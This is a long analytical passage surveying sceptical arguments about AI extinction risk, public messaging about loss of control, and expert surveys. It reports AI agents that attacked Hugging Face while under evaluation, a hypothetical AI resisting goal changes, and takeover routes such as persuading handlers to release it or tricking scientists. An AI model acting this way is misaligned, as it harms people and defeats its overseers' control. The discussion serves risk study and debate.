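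Most of the remaining sceptical arguments could hold even if AI becomes very capable. Some people doubt that clever machines would gain much power, or that they would want it. Others say that nobody can test the claim that AI will kill everyone, or regard the singularity as a kind of religion. People often hold several of these views, but one can be right even if the others are wrong.

### AI as normal technology

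The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. "Normal" is slightly misleading, because they compare AI to electricity and expect its abilities to keep growing indefinitely. But they deny that greater ability automatically brings the power to change the world. People today have far more of that power than their distant ancestors, with much the same brains, because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they compare machines with people who are using AI, and see no useful sense in which the machines will be more intelligent.

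Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as two steps. AI systems become capable enough to gain power, and then they use it against human interests. Pessimists doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing the first by giving each system only the access its job requires, making its actions reversible, and using simpler, more reliable programs to monitor the capable ones. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without relying on alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

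They also expect AI to change society over decades. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they reorganised their factories around the production line, which took about forty years. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself superhuman chess in hours because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve through practice and correction, but they have needed more than twenty years because their mistakes can kill people.

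So far the economy has largely matched the predictions of AI as Normal Technology. The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with its position on safety but accepts this part of its case. Its May 2026 piece *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists his reasons: average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked vulnerable.

Software is the exception. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering was modest. A year later, Claude was writing 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted (quoted in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026), so that judgement is out of date. In a July keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan replied that the slowest stage, in which whole industries reorganise, has not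 really started even in software.

They also predicted that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks, because most tasks don't reward speed as chess does. Research mathematics now looks like one of the few. It suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof and the research requires no trials on patients. Success there doesn't show that AI could run a ministry, but mathematics is a much more important exception than chess.

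Narayanan and Kapoor expect trained people to remain competitive with AI at two tasks: forecasting events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, objected that there is no reason evolution on the savannah would have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that biology doesn't fix human ability, because training, data and tools can all raise it. Their prediction is therefore harder to refute than it looks, since better AI also improves a human team that can use it. They concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. A team of forecasters that did the same might match the machine's score, but it would no longer have much control.

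Their case about safety is weaker than their case about the economy. They acknowledge that a criminal with a powerful model doesn't have to wait for offices and factories to reorganise. They would rather strengthen the targets, for example with better email filters and stricter screening of biological supplies, than restrict the models, which they think would gain a few months at most. The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, even though armies may have strong reasons to give machines power quickly.

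Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* points out that OpenAI had deliberately disabled the safeguards it uses in commercial products and put the agents in a poorly secured test environment. Ordinary safeguards might therefore have prevented the attack, but a leading developer chose not to use them, which counts against the view that ordinary precautions will be enough.

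Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail its early tests, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. A machine that hid its intentions might pass those tests, but they consider deception "a mere engineering problem", since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception. Pessimists doubt that those methods will work on a very capable system.

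Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that their framework held "unless and until" a discontinuity of that kind occurred. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the testing organisation METR has since found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Some critics attribute the speedup to the company's growing spending on computing power.

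AI still does badly at open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment in which agents had six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors, who knew that AI had written the results, rejected both. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that agents achieved at most 15% of the gain from a training technique that people had recently invented. The claim that AI is "nowhere close" to full self-improvement now looks too strong, but AI hasn't achieved it. Even if it did, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect obstacles outside the machine to limit its power.

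### LeCun on architecture, motives and central control

Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, but he thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown. He has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI because they lack a model of the physical world. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering questions about such situations.

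LeCun also argued that a language model's errors must accumulate. If a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each word and can never recover, a 1,000-word answer will be right about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-word answer almost never. But current models can notice mistakes and try again, and they could hardly have produced long computer-checked proofs without doing so.

Language models have therefore exceeded LeCun's forecasts of what they could do. His broader claim about architecture is harder to judge, because developers now combine text prediction with outside tools and extensive trial-and-error training. He still expects machines to surpass people eventually, using a different design.

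LeCun's argument about motives doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, and that machines have no such history. A machine could be far more intelligent than its owner without wanting to be in charge, just as many brilliant scientists don't want to run the laboratory.

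This is a good answer to the fear, common in films, that robots will resent us, but not to Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume that machines enjoy power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to do well on an evaluation, and they did damage without any ambition to rule. LeCun would build machines with objectives that keep them within safe limits. That might work, but someone would have to specify those objectives correctly, which is the problem Wiener described in 1960.

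LeCun told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get all their information through AI. More capable AI would make this danger worse, so the breakthroughs of 2026 aren't evidence against this argument. It is less clear that control is becoming more centralised. A few companies have the best models, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available ones are at most a few months behind. Pessimists can share LeCun's worry but still object to his preference for open models, because nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

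### Whether anyone can test the claim

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, calls percentage estimates of doom "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but nobody has comparable records or an exact model for an AI catastrophe.

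Pessimists often reply that the details don't matter. Stuart Russell observes that chimpanzees probably couldn't list all the ways humans might wipe them out. Soares worries about an AI that could start with almost nothing and develop its own advanced weapons. They may be right, but this reply makes their claim very hard to argue with, because they can answer any obstacle by supposing a machine clever enough to get round it. Finney's chess comparison doesn't help much, because people's only reason for expecting a strong program to win is that such programs have won many games before.

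Khlaaf's objection has limits too. Nobody can safely test whether AI would kill everyone, but researchers can test some of the steps that might lead there, such as whether models deceive their evaluators or escape from a closed environment. A confident claim that AI will never cause extinction is just as hard to test. The objection also contains no prediction about what AI will be able to do, so new capabilities can't refute it. It is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the risk, but it doesn't justify assuming that the risk is zero.

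### From a plan to a pandemic

Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that a machine could easily turn a design for a deadly virus into a pandemic. He compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, because the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right and one misplaced piece can ruin the result. He adds that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws and controls on supplies have kept the weapons rare.

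Making a simple virus may be easier than this suggests. ACS describes how Stanford researchers used a genetic language model to design 16 new viruses, sent the sequences to a mail-order laboratory and got the viruses back in test tubes. The experiment cost at most a couple of hundred thousand dollars. But those viruses infect bacteria, and causing a human pandemic would require much more. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system might trick a scientist into doing the work, since researchers already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares suggests it could use an automated laboratory instead.

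Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that an AI that can design a virus can also help design a vaccine. That is true, but companies would still have to manufacture the vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. The practical obstacles that slow attackers could also slow defenders.

Nuclear weapons present different obstacles. Khlaaf notes that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that someone had to carry Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, inside on a USB drive. Her example shows that a machine could still get in with human help. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, concluded in 2025 that existing safeguards prevent AI from causing a nuclear launch, but that giving AI a role in launch decisions could change this.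 Breakthrough Journal reports that RAND also ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, though billions might still die. The journal reasonably concludes that extinction is too high a bar for judging whether AI is safe.

These objections imply that AI's intellectual abilities will grow much faster than its power over the physical world. This has largely been true so far. AI can prove famous theorems, while Elon Musk's Optimus robots keep missing their release dates. The objections are most convincing against extinction within a few years. They are weaker over longer periods, when people might put AI in charge of many factories and laboratories, and they do little to rule out a loss of control that leaves most people alive.

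### Ideology and distraction

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres question the motives for building AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the project to overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism, and link these to twentieth-century eugenics. They place people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction in the same tradition. Torres and other critics also see religious features in the singularity, such as a final transformation, a godlike intelligence and the promise of immortality.

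*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom and notes that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its share offering.

Yudkowsky's early writing gives this argument some support, as does the hope of many early enthusiasts that the singularity would let them live for ever. But the origins of a belief don't show whether it is true, and Hinton and Bengio came to their fears after decades of building neural networks, not through any of these movements.

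The ideology critique makes few forecasts, but a related account of what language models can do is out of date. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Gebru co-wrote, described them as stitching together sequences of words without reference to meaning. Whatever the models understand, they can now do more than that description suggests. The paper's warnings about bias and environmental harm don't depend on it. Gebru and Torres's argument that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything doesn't depend on it either, and the incidents of summer 2026 give that argument some support.

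Critics also say that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms such as job losses and discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

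This is good evidence against the claim that such headlines make the public care less about present harms, at least in the short term. It doesn't show how the warnings affect legislators' time or research funding, where attention to one problem could easily reduce attention to another. Narayanan and Kapoor also identify a conflict between policies. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power in those companies. Making the models widely available would spread that power but make a dangerous system harder to contain. They think better transparency would help in either case.

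## How loss of control is explained to the general public

The pessimists' full argument takes a book to set out. Most people hear a much shorter version, such as a comparison, a story or a one-sentence statement signed by famous people. Each short version leaves out part of the argument, and listeners often object at the point where something is missing.

### Gorillas and King Midas

One of the best-known comparisons appears in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do about forests and hunting, even though few people wish them any harm. The comparison makes it easy to see how a more intelligent species can end up in charge of a less intelligent one without meaning to. It doesn't show what machines would want, though. Humans evolved to need land and food, and gorillas had no say in how humans turned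 out, whereas developers have a great deal of influence over their models.

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found he couldn't eat. His story shows how a wish granted exactly as worded can ruin the person who made it. Wiener used "The Monkey's Paw" to make the same point. But a god gave Midas his power, so the story doesn't explain how a machine would get any. A present-day language model would also recognize that Midas wanted to keep eating. Neither story explains why a machine able to understand the wish would still pursue the wrong thing.

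A third comparison, from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, deals with that gap better. A child inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. Honest and dishonest candidates all behave well at the interview, so the child can't tell them apart. In a small pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article based on this example, and 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. This is only weak evidence that the comparison works, because readers were judging their own change of mind straight after reading.

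### The paperclip story

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses paperclips in two examples. The first supports his argument that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might be content to serve humanity, he wrote, or its only goal might be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible. In that case, it would resist any attempt to change the goal. In the second example, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and the machine turns the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories.

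Bostrom wrote the paperclip story to show that a highly intelligent machine won't necessarily have human values, an idea he later called the orthogonality thesis. Making paperclips is a harmless goal, so the example illustrates how a machine could destroy the world without having a sinister one.

Audiences usually hear a story about a careless order. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* describes someone telling an AI to produce as many paperclips as possible, and the AI takes the instruction too far. One could reply that a clever machine would know what its owner meant, and Bostrom would have agreed. In the paper that describes his paperclip maker, he suggested asking a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request. His paperclip maker understands people perfectly well but has a different goal from theirs. Yudkowsky, who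 posted an early version of the idea on the Extropians' mailing list, has since said that his meaning was even further from the popular version. He meant that people give a machine one goal and it ends up with another that looks arbitrary to them.

Gulf News also presents the paperclips as an example of what Bostrom called a "false utopia". The example doesn't fit, because nobody would welcome the paperclips, and Bostrom used the phrase for a subtler failure in which the machine creates a world that people would welcome now but that has lost something essential.

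The main thing the story doesn't explain is how the machine became able to defeat anyone who tries to stop it, so people reasonably ask why nobody unplugs it. Bostrom gave his answer elsewhere in the paper. He thought AI might go from human-level to superintelligent in days, so the first superintelligence might have no rival. He also thought that even if it could only exchange text, it might talk its handlers into releasing it. Someone who rejects the fast transition, as Caplan does, can accept everything the story was meant to show without worrying much about it.

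The story, like the orthogonality thesis, doesn't show how likely such a goal is. Bostrom wasn't using it to argue for a halt. He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology.

### Statements and open letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted it to become common knowledge that many experts shared these concerns.

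The statement is persuasive because of its signatures. It contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it. That made it good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously, but it did not explain why.

Open letters combine an explanation of the risk with a demand. The March 2023 letter, quoted in Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023), called for AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The copy kept by Longterm Wiki shows that the letter made its case partly through rhetorical questions, which started with propaganda and lost jobs and ended with "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 letter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong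 public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates.

The signers of Pacing the Frontier, in July 2026, asked for much less. They wanted the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. But many of them were building the technology, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included senior executives. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which unsettled even Altman, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

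Organisers of an open letter usually have to choose between making a strong demand and getting many insiders to sign. The Decoder observes that the people who signed Pacing the Frontier don't agree with each other, which is easier to overlook when the text is so short.

### A vivid story or an abstract argument

In longer formats, the problem is instead how specific to be. After resigning, Coxon wrote that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

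A specific scenario helps the public picture a loss of control, but it also gives critics details to attack. Each added step makes the whole story less likely, even if every step sounds reasonable. A critic who finds a flaw in one step, perhaps by showing that the virus wouldn't spread, has refuted that story but not the general claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win. The general claim is very hard to picture, and sceptics such as Khlaaf say nobody can test it.

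*AI 2027* (2025) describes in detail, with dates, how a fictional company automates its own research. It has two endings, one in which people lose control and one in which they slow down in time. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later turned it into a video. Dates make a scenario feel urgent and let readers check it against events, but some readers will take one missed date as proof that everything else is wrong.

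Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, doubt that such scenarios move the public much. They argue that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a story that depends on it feels unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover either, which they contrast with the situation of people who watched *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. Its viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

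Films such as *The Terminator* show machines out of control, but they do it with killer robots and heroes, which can make the real argument look like entertainment. Bostrom's thought experiments may have a similar drawback. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that "wonderful stories" make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

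Newspapers often print lists of ways the world might end. A list in Gulf News covers nuclear war, engineered diseases, misaligned AI and a takeover of the internet. These dangers differ. In the bioweapon scenario, which Gulf News takes from RAND, people plan and carry out the attack. A takeover of the internet might cause chaos without ending humanity. A reader could easily conclude that ruling out each item on the list also rules out loss of control.

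A trade book has room for both the general argument and an illustrative story. Yudkowsky and Soares put their conclusion in the title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so many people see it without ever reading the reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that such a blunt reminder of death makes most people defensive. But writing a book also leads to invitations to give talks, and one of those talks produced some evidence.

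### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that training on human writing might make language models easier to align. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the results of identical anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

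The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven probability ranges.

| Measure (89 people) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
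| Agree that AI extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look larger than it was, because it could only jump from one wide range to the next. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their estimate, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Those who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

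The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to attend an evening about a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about 50% when they arrived. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave an average of 16.2%. The results omit about half of those present, and no comparison group heard a different talk. People also answered just after listening to Soares, one of the study's two authors, and some may have felt pressure to agree. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, at least for that evening, but it can't show how the same talk would affect people who would not have chosen to attend.

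### Experiments on wording

Randomised experiments avoid the self-selection problem because the researchers decide who sees which message. Hoes and Gilardi showed every group except a control group five headlines with short introductions, all rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the New York Times so that they differed only in content. In two of the three experiments, headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The effect is small, but participants saw only five headlines.

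Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages from a pool of 18 covering six themes, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about extinction came last.

The two results are compatible, because a headline can make someone a little more worried about extinction and still be worse than a message about jobs at getting them to write to their representative. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should build support through everyday concerns. But voters who are worried about jobs may get laws that protect jobs and do nothing about loss of control.

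Arguments in plain text seem to move people even less. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which people estimated the probability of extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments and then gave a new estimate. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the average rose by about 1.3%. People rated a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, among the most compelling of the eleven. An argument that AI would be a "second species", similar to Russell's gorilla argument, did worse than arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control.

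The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst. One reader suggested that this was because the argument put the experts' figure at around 5%, while the participants' own average was 24%. Participants who learned that experts were less worried than they were had a good reason to worry less.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a similar result with appeals to authority. The research firm played scripts to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to show their reactions. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, many were horrified, and they stopped dismissing future risks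 as fearmongering.

This was not a randomised test, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so mentioning the attack may not account for all of the improvement. But a real incident is a promising answer to Coxon's difficulty, because it is specific and nobody can accuse the speaker of making it up. Audiences may still take too much from it. The attack showed that AI agents can do serious damage that nobody asked for, which falls far short of showing that they could take over the world.

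Another possibility is to let people imagine the details themselves. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on distant policy risks, people used generative AI to help write their own imagined episode. Compared with a ready-made story, this shifted attitudes to satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations but attitudes to science funding by only 0.16, perhaps because people already had firmer views on funding. Nobody has shown that this method would work for AI takeover, and heavy news coverage since September may have made people's views on that firmer too.

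### What the polls found

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers.

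The public was already worried before that month's warnings. In February, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and in May a YouGov poll (2026) found 71%. Pew also recorded 16% as "not sure". Excluding them would raise its figure to 75%, so the comparison gives no sign of a rise. The warnings may have strengthened existing worries, which a question about speed wouldn't detect.

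When people tell pollsters that AI is developing "too fast", their answer doesn't show whether they fear losing control of it or are worried about something else. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, mentioned *The Terminator*, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast", and people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

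CBS News asked more directly about machines that act on their own in a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. This position is closer to Amodei's than to Yudkowsky's.

Broad agreement with warnings about AI is also not new. In May 2023, 61% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI *could* threaten the future of civilisation, and that July 70% of US voters in a YouGov poll agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. But Trippenbach and colleagues drew on a June 2025 survey that asked people in five countries to name important problems without prompting, and AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. It is easier to agree that something should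 be a priority when you don't have to rank it against other problems.

### Fear, advertising and fatalism

Critics have complained about these messages since the first letters. In 2023 the editors of Nature wrote that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told the ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). A frightening message about a real danger is a public service, so which of them is right depends mostly on how large the risk is, the same question the complaint about fear is meant to set aside.

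Others suspect that the warnings are advertising. A writer for Flux asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that companies find it cheaper to warn of a hypothetical threat than to fix present harms. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, thinks the scenarios help the labs recruit. But Hinton and Bengio also signed the 2023 statement, and neither was selling a chatbot. Pacing the Frontier is harder to explain as advertising, since its signers wanted a way to slow down their own employers, although asking for one does not hurt those companies until somebody uses it.

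There is less evidence about fatalism. Theusch told the Associated Press that there was nothing he could do to control AI, and some people who hear that everyone will die may well give up. The Harvard audience moved slightly the other way. More of them strongly supported making the risk a global priority after the talk, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought disaster was unavoidable. But nobody asked them again a month later, so it is unclear whether the shift lasted. Communicators can also end with proposals for action. The script that Engagious recommends finishes with specific measures, such as government testing and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, and Engagious's conservative participants accepted these more readily than "more regulation" in general.

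## What surveys and forecasting panels of experts found

Surveys give very different estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. In 2026 the median estimate was about 2% among superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and 25% among leaders of the AI safety field. The typical AI researcher's estimate falls in between. These groups disagree, but the organisers also asked them about different disasters, in different words and with different deadlines, so the gap between the estimates is a poor measure of the disagreement.

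### The AI Impacts surveys

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early poll in 2012 and 2013. They asked people at AI conferences, members of the Greek AI society and the field's most cited researchers when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their paper, reposted as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), gives an overall median of 2040. The mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the average.

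AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, borrowed the term for a much larger series of surveys but defined it more strictly. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It collected answers for a fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in a report announced as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

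For that round, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% answered, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2059, then 2047, and now 2042. The expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. The largest change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives that change as 13 years, which would put the 2022 date at 2060.

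AI Impacts calculates these dates by fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2042, though it's possible that hardly anyone chose that year.

In the most quoted question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2016, AI Impacts asked instead about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median probability of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction.

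The doubling of the median exaggerates the change. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few of them change their answers. AI Impacts asked three versions of the question. In the latest round, 51% of respondents across all three versions gave at least 10%. If two or three in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. In 2023 the share giving at least 10% was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the version. Researchers probably became more worried, but the two-point rise in the mean is a better measure of how much.

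Experts disagree about how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked them which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. In the latest round, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. Experts agreed more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

Researchers worry about other risks from AI more often than about extinction. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

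All these answers predate the attack on Hugging Face and the mathematical proofs of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the magazine Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet almost half expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the poll can't show whether researchers' support for a slowdown has grown since 2024.

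### Superforecasters and expert panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. Karger, who helped run it, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers distinguished extinction from "catastrophic risk", meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 4% for nuclear weapons. The median AI specialist gave AI a 12% chance.

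The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. The ninth wave, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, covered catastrophe. Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article gives the main results. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe of this size at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years.

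The experts' figure for 2100 fell from 12% to 5%, but this is weak evidence that experts became less worried, because the two figures came from different groups. The tournament's 12% came from specialists in AI, while LEAP has a much broader panel. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, along with computer scientists and people in industry. The superforecasters' figures are easier to compare. Their figure for 2100 barely changed, but their figure for 2030 rose from 0.01% to 0.1%.

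LEAP also asked how the answers would change with the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Two people who agree on how dangerous a given pace would be could therefore give very different figures because they expect different paces.

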